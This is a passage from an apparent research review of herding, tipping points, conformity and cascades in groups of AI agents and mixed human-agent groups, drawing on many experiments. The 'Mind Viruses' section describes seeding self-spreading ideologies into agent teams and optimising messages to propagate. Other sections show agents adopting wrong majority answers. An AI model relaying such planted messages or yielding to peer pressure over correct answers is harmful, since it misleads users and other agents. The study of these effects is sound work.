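For premises 2 and 3, it matters less whether an agent is privately convinced or merely complies, because its contacts can respond only to what it writes or does. An agent that gives an answer without being convinced still exposes others to it, whereas a convinced agent that keeps quiet does not. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents holding the false answer endorsed it in only about a third of their turns. The distinction matters more for premise 4. Agents that merely complied may return to their earlier answers once the pressure stops, but if their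 private answers have changed, fewer members are left who could correct the group.

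## Herding, tipping points and correction in groups of AI agents

Premise 4 is that a group does not correct itself. A response curve measured on one agent can only suggest whether this is true. Researchers have now also run whole groups of AI agents long enough to see where the groups end up.

The results concern four properties of groups. Herding means that members choose what others have chosen instead of following their own judgement. A group depends on early choices if the same members, given the same options, could have reached a different outcome had someone else gone first. A committed minority tips a group when it becomes large enough that the rest adopt its position. A group corrects itself when it moves back towards its members' independent choices.

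Herding, tipping, correction and dependence on early choices can each occur without the others. Where people sit in a cinema depends on who chose first, since nobody can take an occupied seat, but they aren't herding if they spread out. One guest who never eats meat can tip a dinner party into serving vegetarian food without changing anyone's taste. If an office opens an hour early because of a misprinted notice, the staff will correct the mistake if everyone checks the time, even if no one looks at what colleagues do. Herding can also be predictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that when a music site lists songs in order of quality, social influence still produces huge hits, but always the same ones.

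### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, who formed an independent "world", saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads showed how popular each song was when people couldn't see others' choices. The other visitors were divided among eight separate worlds, which all started with zero downloads. They also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

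The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. In the second experiment, visitors who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and made a song's success differ more between worlds, and both effects were larger in the second. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom became hits, but any result was possible for the rest.

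These worlds showed herding and dependence on early choices, but later work found that they also tended to correct themselves. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 visitors a song market with the popularity ranking inverted. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), Van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which early information had strongly favoured worse options, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with enough participants for each trial to settle, and the better option eventually won every time.

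*The marginal majority effect* (2024) gives a condition under which groups fail to correct themselves. Suppose 55% of people would choose A over B without seeing anyone else's choice, but B happens to be slightly ahead. If B's small lead lowers A's share of new choices to 52%, A still gains on B and will overtake it. If the lead lowers A's share to 48%, B can stay ahead indefinitely. Lock-in is possible when a bare majority influences choices more than the difference in quality does. In the paper's tests on matters of fact and taste, groups corrected themselves when the majority's influence was weaker.

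### Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab for AI agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from its training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It chose four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four songs to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

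For each of 13 models, one independent world had 1,440 agents who saw no counts. Eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order. Another eight worlds with strong influence also had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles sorted by count. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

The main measure was how far recommendations in an influenced world diverged from those in the independent world. If *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the influenced world and *q*(*i*) its share in the independent one, the divergence is

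Σ *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)).

On average, Hashemi and colleagues found about nine times as much divergence among AI agents as among the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as much under strong influence. Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so nine times the divergence can come from a shift only about three times as large. For example, if two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a 60 to 40 split gives a divergence of 0.02, a 70 to 30 split gives four times that, and a 79 to 21 split gives nine times.

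The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Models that reason before they answer diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. The table shows how closely songs' shares under influence matched their shares in the independent world, and how closely the choices of the first 30 agents (or people) matched those of everyone after them. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The capability score combines results from other tests.

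| Population | Capability score | Match with independent world, weak influence | Same, strong influence | First 30 match the rest, weak influence | Same, strong influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Music Lab) | | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
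| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

In the last row, under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined what the next 690 recommended, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered. The high figures for GPT-5 are weaker evidence of influence, because its early and later agents both tended to recommend songs that GPT-5 favors anyway and would have agreed to some extent without any influence. The variation in a song's share between parallel worlds is a better test of dependence on early choices. This variation was greater for all 13 models than for people under weak influence, but slightly smaller for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash than for people under strong influence.

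Hashemi and colleagues measured self-correction by splitting the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and checking whether the later half was closer to the independent ranking. It was closer in 15 of 16 worlds for people, and their average rank correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The change for AI agents was positive or negative depending on the model and the world, and averaged about zero under strong influence.

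This is the most direct evidence for premise 4 so far, though the contrast may partly come from how much there was to correct. GPT-5's worlds stayed closer to GPT-5's independent choices than the human worlds did to people's independent choices, so they had less to correct. But Gemma 3 4B's worlds had plenty to correct and still stayed where their first agents had put them. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still have come if the worlds had run for longer.

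The comparison with people calls for caution because the two experiments differed in many ways. People listened to music, decided for themselves how many songs to try, and downloaded what they liked. Agents read lyrics, always tried four songs, and made recommendations. Only a new experiment that gives people the agents' task could show how much of the gap between people and agents is due to these differences. One difference probably makes the gap look too small. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, which most of the models hardly did. Some of the apparent herding among people under strong influence may therefore just be a habit of starting at the top.

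The agents in each group also ran on a single model and couldn't talk to one another, and there were no right answers. When agents could try 12 songs instead of four, influence had less effect, though the pattern across models stayed much the same. Hiding the counts would remove this form of influence, along with any useful information in them.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested what happens when someone tries to steer the group, which nobody did in Music Lab. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who always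 used a different one.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to take over in one but succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

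Confederates who make up a quarter of a group can be enough to tip it because a few members will, by chance, meet many of them within a short time. Suppose everyone remembers their last 12 partners and uses the name that most of them used, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If 25% of partners use the new name, a member has about a 3% chance of switching to it. Those who switch expose others to the new name, which makes everyone more likely to switch. With 24% confederates, this process stalls when between 7% and 8% of the other members have switched, but with 25% it never stalls. In their own version of this model, Centola and colleagues put the tipping point for large groups at 24.3%. They stress that 25% is not universal, and in their model people with shorter memories are easier to tip.

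For AI agents, the figure varies widely. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a similar game with letters of the alphabet, usually in groups of 24. Agents gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered their last five rounds. The prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a group, yet every group agreed on a letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn that letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B switched from one letter to another without any committed agents.

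Testing a single agent wouldn't have revealed which letter the group would usually settle on. Llama 3.1 70B chose Q and M almost equally often on each of its first two turns, but favoured M by its third. For example, an agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many pairings, such differences usually led the group to settle on M.

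The extremes of this range need some caution. The 2% figure was one agent in a group of 48 whose members remembered only three rounds. For the other models, a takeover counted only if it was complete within 30 rounds, so a slower one would have counted as a failure. But these details don't fully explain the range. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of eight words for emotions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of the population could replace one of these words with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

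A tipping point therefore depends on the pair of options and the population, and a group that resists one challenge may give way at once to another. Switching isn't a mistake in these games, since no letter is better than another and agents earn more points by matching their partners. The results show how easily a minority can move a group whose members are rewarded for agreeing, but we may learn little from them about groups trying to get something right. Conventions may also work differently in groups that mix people and agents.

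### Trapped against their own preference

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on opinions where models do have preferences, using 100 pairs of opposing positions that ranged from globalism and nationalism to cats and dogs. In each step, one of 50 agents saw a list of the positions the other 49 supported and had to name the one it wanted to support. The agent had no record of its own earlier choice.

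Let *m* be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed the curve

½ (1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))),

which physicists use to describe magnets. Here *β* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time. If it sees 95% of the others supporting B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts out close to unanimous for B will therefore stay there, with about 94% supporting B, although its members lean towards A.

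A group can be trapped like this if *β* is above 1 and the leaning, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*).

When *β* = 2, this limit is 0.27. Agents at the limit would choose A 74% of the time when shown an even split, so even a fairly clear preference does not protect a group from getting stuck on the side its agents disfavour. The share of pairs inside the limit was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours. The formula correctly identified the pairs on which groups stayed there and those on which they recovered.

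De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents to groups of 50 and later removed them. Gemma 3 27B leans towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but 35 stubborn agents pushed a group to the second position, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change. The 35 agents were a large minority, at 41% of the total, but the researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough for some pairs of positions.

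Their own equations suggest that the shifts they call irreversible can be reversed. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to move a group of 50 from A to B, and the group stays on B once they leave. But three agents who never give up A would be enough to bring it back, because the others already lean towards A. Lock-in of this kind would last only as long as nobody kept arguing for the original position, or the group couldn't hear those who did.

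"Misalignment" is also a broad label here. It covers any position opposite to the one a group reaches from an even start, so a group that would normally prefer cats is misaligned if it settles on dogs. The prompt gave the agents no facts or arguments, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it. Letting agents remember their own positions should make a trap harder to fall into, since Ni and Zou's agents resisted their peers much better when they could see their earlier answers. But agents already in the trap would remember supporting the wrong side, which could make it harder to leave.

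### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

When a question has a right answer, a group's ability to recover from a mistake depends on how readily its agents accept corrections and how readily they accept errors. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tests both in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read one-line answers from six scripted peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. Models that were right at first switched to a wrong answer 15.6% of the time in the baseline, and 62.9% of the time when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Models that were wrong at first switched to the right answer 32.7% of the time in the baseline, and 51.5% of the time when all six peers were right.

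Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it, because unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of misleading by 47 percentage points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of correction by 19. But the right answer already leads by three votes to one in the baseline. Making all the peers wrong removes that lead and gives six votes to a wrong answer, whereas making them all right adds only three votes to the right one. The gap is smaller when the two unanimous groups are compared directly, at 63% misled against 52% corrected. The paper also acknowledges that questions a model at first gets wrong are likely to be harder. The models also differed greatly. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (96%) or right (98%), while Gemma-2-9B rarely followed them in either case.

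The experiment is better evidence that these models amplify the majority answer, whatever it is. Another result may matter more for premise 4. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 57% of the models that had started with a different wrong answer switched to it. In the baseline, 21% moved to another wrong answer. The correct answer can usually win a group vote when errors are scattered over several options, but it may lose once they gather on one.

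Prompts that encourage reflection made models less likely to switch answers, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Asking models to reconsider their final answer lowered the share misled by unanimous peers from 64% to 41%, but also lowered the share corrected from 53% to 33%. Most of these reductions came from models going back to their first answer, right or wrong. Labelling a peer "team leader" or "research director" made models more likely to follow it, whether or not it was right.

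### Will stronger models solve the problem?

Hashemi and colleagues give the best reason to think so. Across their 13 models, more capable models showed less divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Groups of more capable models were also more predictable. If the trend continues, newer models should herd less than people do, at least when choosing songs.

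De Marzo and colleagues expect the opposite. They compared a larger model with a smaller one in three model families. In each family, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely, though the difference was large in only one. They suggest that better models attend more to the social information in a prompt.

The two findings may be compatible, because De Marzo and colleagues tested models with little or no reasoning, while the models that did best in the music experiment all reasoned before answering. The Gemma models in the music experiment don't reason before answering, and their results agree with De Marzo and colleagues' finding, since the 27B model strayed much further from its independent choices than the 12B model did. So size by itself may increase herding, and reasoning may reduce it. The difference in tasks may also matter, because agents in the music experiment could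 reason about the lyrics, while those in the other study saw only a list of other agents' opinions. Running the same models on both tasks, with and without reasoning, would show which difference matters.

Even in the music experiment, the trend was less clear among the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest capability score, but under weak influence it strayed further from its independent choices than GPT-5 did. Less herding also didn't bring reliable self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues expect stronger models to resist influence on simple tasks like this one. But they warn that errant cascades could become more common as agents take on harder tasks, where they can argue with one another and may have incentives to agree.

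## Influence passed on at second hand

An AI agent that persuades its contacts has a wider effect if they go on to persuade others, as they will under premise 2. A contact relays influence only if the next receiver's position changes. In the office example, Dev's agent put the recommendation in the project notes. If Omar had read the notes and ignored them, the agent would have repeated the recommendation without relaying any influence. Researchers therefore have to measure changes in the receivers' positions, since a count of reposts shows only how many chances there were to influence someone.

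A persuaded agent also may not act on its new view. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) compared how agents worked on coding and web research tasks after a persuasive conversation and after a neutral one of the same length. It found no reliable link between how easily agents changed their stated view and how much their later work changed.

### What relaying adds

Let *R* be the average number of further adoptions that each adopter causes. One seed causes *R* adoptions, those adopters cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the seed, is

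1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

This gives the earlier totals of two adopters at *R* = 0.5 and ten at *R* = 0.9. At *R* = 0.99 the total is 100, so when *R* is close to 1, a small error in measuring it changes the total greatly. At *R* = 0.1, relaying adds only 11% to what the seeds achieve, so premise 2 is true but hardly matters.

If each adopter meets *n* others and persuades each with probability *p*, then *R* = *np*, and the spread grows when *n* is more than 1/*p*. When agents differ in how strongly they influence one another, a table of those influences replaces *R*. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models false claims this way. They die out if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much it amplifies a claim from one round to the next, has an absolute value below 1.

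The formula assumes that each adopter causes the same number of adoptions on average, however many others have adopted. This assumption fails for complex contagion. In the earlier network, where each member has four contacts and a threshold of two, *R* is zero for a single seed, so the formula predicts that no number of seeds will gain a follower. But seeding 12% of the members converts everyone.

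We can't tell whether a spread was ever growing by measuring *R* after the cascade ends. At that point, the average number of further adoptions per adopter is the number of adopters who weren't seeds divided by the number of all adopters. This is below 1 for every cascade that starts from a seed, including one that converts the whole network. It also changes with the share of members who are seeds. In this network it is 0.55 with 10% as seeds, 0.63 with 11% and 0.88 with 12%, even though the people, their ties and their thresholds are the same each time.

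### Direct and relayed influence in 4,400 simulations

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* is a detailed attempt to separate the two kinds of influence. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with four models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, whose ties they copied from Twitter. One persuader argued for the statement in every run, and a second argued against it in half of them. The remaining agents could post, comment, repost, like, follow others or do nothing. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked these agents how far they agreed with the statement on a seven-point scale. They then turned the model's probabilities for the seven answers into one score from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

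They then counted two kinds of item that each agent saw in each round: those that came straight from a persuader, and those that started with a persuader but arrived through another agent that was on that persuader's side at the time. The table shows the change in an agent's score associated with one more item of each kind.

| Item seen | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
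| Two persuaders: direct, for | +0.55 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Two persuaders: relayed, for | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Two persuaders: direct, against | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Two persuaders: relayed, against | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.53 |
| One persuader: direct | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| One persuader: relayed | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

With two persuaders, direct exposure was associated with movement in the expected direction on every model. Relayed arguments against the statement were too, but relayed arguments for it made almost no difference. An agent saw about 50 items from each persuader during a run. The paper's estimated total shift was 22 to 32 points from direct exposure to the opponent and 1.5 to 5.3 points from relayed exposure. Relaying added between about a twentieth and a quarter to the opponent's direct effect. A relayed item had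 as much effect as a direct one only on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The relayed figures also vary with the method of analysis. For GPT-4o, the association with relayed arguments against the statement is 0.17 points in the basic analysis. It falls to 0.02, and is no longer statistically significant, when the researchers allow for differences between agents, rounds, networks and topics. It rises to 0.35 when they also allow for the agent's previous score. The researchers suggest that agents' tendency to drift back from extreme positions had hidden the effect. This is possible, but the direct associations stayed significant in every version.

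Another problem is that the researchers calculated each agent's starting position from its place in the network. When there were two persuaders, agents close to the opponent began by disagreeing with the statement, and so did many of the neighbours who passed the opponent's posts to them. This builds homophily into the experiment, so agents may agree with their neighbours because they started out alike, not because the neighbours influenced them. The paper therefore describes its results as associations. Its title claims more than that, and more than the results support, since most of the measured influence came from the persuaders themselves. Randomly hiding some reposts from some agents would be a much better test of whether relays matter.

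The results with one persuader are harder to interpret because most agents moved, yet neither kind of exposure predicted movement. On GPT-4o, 53% of agents ended in favour of the statement after rising at least ten points. Perhaps nearly every agent saw the persuader so often that a few more posts made no difference. Some agents may also have drifted from their assigned position towards the one the model would take anyway, but the main experiment had no runs without a persuader to check this. A small additional test suggests that the message did matter. When the researchers reversed the persuader's message on the same network, the average movement changed direction in three of the four combinations of model and setting they tried.

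Density appeared to have opposite effects in the two settings. With one persuader, as described earlier, far fewer agents moved towards it in the densest network than in the others. With two, 49% to 68% of agents in the densest network moved towards the first persuader, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 55% in the other networks. The researchers think that other agents' messages drown out a lone persuader in a dense network, but that when two compete, the same connections reinforce whichever side takes the lead. Starting opinions could also explain the result with one persuader, because nearly all the agents in the dense network started out somewhat or strongly in favour and so had less room to move up. Only one of the five networks was dense, so the reversal may have little to do with density.

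The agents rarely mentioned that their views had changed. Only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal and 0.11% a firmer position, while 12.4% softened an earlier one. By the second or third round, 94% of messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used, such as citing an authority. Much of this overlap could be chance rather than relaying, because the researchers distinguished only six types and a message could contain several. Someone who read only the posts would miss most of the changes in view, which is why the study needed a belief probe.

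### Messages that ask to be passed on

A more direct way to study relaying is to put agents in a chain. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six programmers an ideology to spread. The ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI. Some spread well when the first agent could message the whole team. When it could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, few agents adopted them, because the ideas usually failed to spread beyond that colleague. This is a reason not to infer premise 2 from premise 1.

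In longer chains, each agent met the next one briefly and then lost its memory, except for what it had saved in files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but only after an automated search had selected versions that spread well and kept their meaning. These messages asked their readers to pass them on, so ordinary opinions would probably spread less well.

The content often changed as it spread. In one chain, a message about the agents' dependence on American technology turned into a note about the type of computer they were running on. Such messages could keep spreading just as well while the original ideology faded. *R* therefore depends on what counts as an adoption, and can be above 1 for passing something on but below 1 for the view someone wanted to spread.

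Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Some warned agents talked the sender out of the idea. Susceptibility varied a lot between models, and more capable ones were not always more resistant. When the researchers built a small copy of Moltbook and sent the messages through public posts, ordinary persuasion did not produce a lasting spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts diluted the original message.

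### What spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest natural setting in which researchers have looked for relays among agents. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, much as people do on Reddit.

AI agents rarely hold conversations on Moltbook. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents from the site's first month. Two thirds of the posts received no comment, and only 0.5% of exchanges reached a reply to a reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site looked like social media but lacked its sustained exchanges.

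Some activity looked like a cascade. In Feng and colleagues' data, 57% of all posts were commands in a token-trading scheme, and agents published more than 356,000 of them on 9 February, 96% of that day's posts. But the agents may have been following their owners' instructions rather than influencing one another. Feng and colleagues also found that later conflict was more likely in threads with early hostility. That could be contagion, or some topics may provoke everyone who reads about them. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly notes that a reply in its own Moltbook data shows only an association between two posts.

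Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to trace ideas through the site and identified 10,323 cascades. They counted a cascade whenever at least two agents used the same phrase, even one of only two words. This produced 8.6 million adoptions from about 2.7 million interactions, so many of the adoptions must be cases where agents were just using common expressions.

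Yee and Koh's two statistical models also give conflicting results. In the first, agents were more likely to use a phrase the more often they had been exposed to it. Yee and Koh say that each exposure added less than the one before, a pattern that fits neither simple nor complex contagion. But if the model uses plain counts of exposures, as it appears to, their coefficients suggest the S-shaped curve of a complex contagion. The chance of adoption would be 1% after one exposure, 3% after five, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty, with each exposure adding more than the last until about the thirteenth. In the second model, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. This could be because agents who have seen a phrase many times without using it are probably the ones least inclined to use it. Neither model shows whether seeing a phrase caused an agent to repeat it.

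Most results show little sign that influence travels far. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interaction did not make agents more alike and that influence did not last. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that the traits of a post faded within two replies. In threads started by accounts that seemed to have human help, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in the first layer of replies and 16 in the second. The paper calls this a forgetting mechanism, but a short reply can still agree with a long post. Only 267 threads were deep enough to include in the analysis.

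### How much of it came from people

Nobody knows how many of these posts agents wrote without human prompting. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and a flaw in the site let outsiders post as any of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents on the site normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting them. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly, 55% irregularly, and the rest in between.

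The paper also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the site, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Agents may still have relayed these themes to one another afterwards, but about 91% of the posts and comments about them were new posts and few were replies, so the activity looks more like many separate announcements than a spreading conversation.

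Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement, because an unreliable server could also cause it. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. The paper argues that agents with human help returned first, since 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But it also reports that 48% of active accounts posted regularly over the first few days, and attributes this to automatic agents resuming before their owners did. These two explanations are hard to reconcile. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is probably right that public records can't settle how much of the activity came from human prompting.

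Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for premise 2. It is also weak evidence against it, because real relays could be hidden among the spam, and agents whose owners want them to be influenced by others might behave differently. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the site for self-spreading ideas and found several attempts, but none that was very successful.

### Do people pass on what an AI persuaded them of?

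Agents could also pass ideas to their owners. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that many agents on Moltbook also work as personal assistants or programmers. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested part of this route in text conversations between a person, an AI that tried to persuade them and a second AI that listened. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI appeared to be persuaded, and less when it resisted. Because they also heard the original argument, the experiment shows that the second AI could reinforce it, but doesn't test whether the second AI could have passed the idea on by itself.

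There is very little evidence on whether people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others who never spoke to it, and there seems to be no published experiment that measures this. Studies of AI persuasion usually measure effects only on the person in the conversation, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) does. The Twitter experiment by Mønsted and colleagues came closer, because people retweeted what the bots had posted. But those bots were simple scripts, and nobody measured whether the retweets changed anyone's mind.

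People relay some things they learn from other people, such as the health practices in Honduras. The phone coupons give a rough idea of how far influence might spread this way. With about 65 contacts each and a one-point effect from a single friend, *R* would be about 0.64, excluding the contact who passed the coupon on, and each seed would lead to a total of 2.8 adopters. A political opinion could spread much less than a coupon, since people may keep it to themselves, or more, if they argue about it often. To find out, researchers could randomly choose who talks to a persuasive AI and then survey those people's friends, who had no contact with it.

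## Groups that mix people and AI agents

Suppose we know how far something spreads among people alone and among AI agents alone. The simplest guess about a mixed group is the average of the two results, weighted by the share of members who are agents. If *H* is the result for people, *A* the result for agents and *q* the share of agents, the guess is

(1 − *q*)*H* + *qA*.

Averaging the results for all-human and all-agent groups can give a badly wrong prediction for a mixed group, even if everyone behaves exactly as they would among their own kind. Take the earlier network in which everyone has four contacts, and suppose that people adopt after two of their contacts have and agents adopt after one has. A single seed persuades nobody if all the members are people and converts everyone if they are all agents. With 20% agents in random positions, a seed gains about two followers, however large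 the network is, whereas the average predicts that it will convert 20% of the network. The spread dies out because each new adopter has three other contacts, of which only one in five is an agent, so it prompts an average of 0.6 further adoptions. Once agents make up more than a third of the network, that figure exceeds one and a single seed can convert everyone. With 40% agents it is 1.2, and a seed converts the whole network, including the people, slightly more than half the time.

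The average can also fail because people and agents change their behaviour when they meet, which only experiments can reveal.

### Who holds the well-connected positions

In *Heterogeneous update processes shape information cascades in social networks*, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025) simulated mixtures like this one in networks of 1,000 members with an average of four contacts each. Simple spreaders repeatedly copy a random contact, so they eventually adopt if any contact has. Threshold-based spreaders follow Watts's rule, except that the share of adopting contacts must exceed the threshold, not just reach it. Each cascade began with one random seed.

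In random networks with a threshold of 25%, cascades took off only when simple spreaders made up more than about 15% of members. The paper's rough formula puts the minimum too high, at 25%, because it leaves out threshold-based spreaders with three contacts or fewer, who adopt after a single contact does. Watts's cascade condition includes these spreaders, which he calls "vulnerable", and gives 17%.

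When both types were placed at random in networks with a few very well-connected hubs, even a small share of simple spreaders enlarged the cascades. But when threshold-based spreaders tended to occupy the hubs and had a threshold of 50%, they could hold a cascade back even if they made up only 30% of members. If the hubs were also connected mainly to members with few contacts, cascades rarely took off unless more than 80% of members were simple spreaders.

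Pinheiro and Vasconcelos suggest that bots could act as simple spreaders and that cautious, well-connected people could filter what the bots spread. If so, adding a few agents would have a large effect in a network close to its tipping point, but very little effect in one where the hubs are hard to persuade. This depends on whether agents adopt more readily than people.

### Measured thresholds in a simulated mixture

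Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared the adoption thresholds of people and language models. Their human data came from an earlier study, in which 277 people made choices about energy policies and 284 made choices about messaging apps. In each of 14 questions, a person chose one of three options or none, knowing what percentage of their friends had adopted each one. The researchers then asked language models the same kind of question, telling each model to answer as a particular participant and describing that person's age, education, income and other characteristics.

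From the choices they estimated how much each respondent valued an app's features and how much weight, *γ*, the respondent gave to friends. If *U*₀ is the value of keeping things as they are and *U* the value of the new app's features, the threshold is

(*U*₀ − *U*) / *γ*.

Someone who prefers the old app by one unit, and would gain two units if all their friends switched, has a threshold of 50%. If the gain were five units, the threshold would be 20%. A threshold can also be low because the respondent likes the new app.

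All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. Many people would adopt or refuse an option regardless of what their friends chose, while most of the models' thresholds were close to zero, so the models resemble simple spreaders. For energy policies, friends' choices accounted for 13% of the weight in people's decisions, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini was the exception at 12%, and its thresholds followed a pattern closer to people's, though they were still lower on average.

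The researchers then gave these thresholds to the members of 18 friendship networks from American schools and made 1% of them seeds. When 20% of the members were GPT-3.5 agents, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as among people alone, and apps gained 2.22 times as many users. Across 155,520 simulations covering all five models and four ways of choosing the seeds, average adoption rose with the share of agents.

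GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the effect also appears in newer models. A bigger limitation is that people and agents mixed only in the simulation. The figures also count human and agent adopters together. If an app reached 10% of an all-human network and 22% of a mixed one, the extra adopters could all be agents, so the study doesn't establish that agents lead more people to adopt.

It also assumes that people give an agent's choice the same weight as a friend's. Suppose someone with a threshold of 30% has ten contacts, and only four of them, all agents, have adopted. If agents count as much as friends, the share of adopters is 40%, so this person adopts too. If each agent counts for half as much, the share is 20% and the person doesn't adopt.

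### People who take the other road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put people and agents into the same groups and ran eight groups of each mix. In each of 40 rounds, each group's 20 players chose between two identical roads. A road took close to 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 when everybody used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

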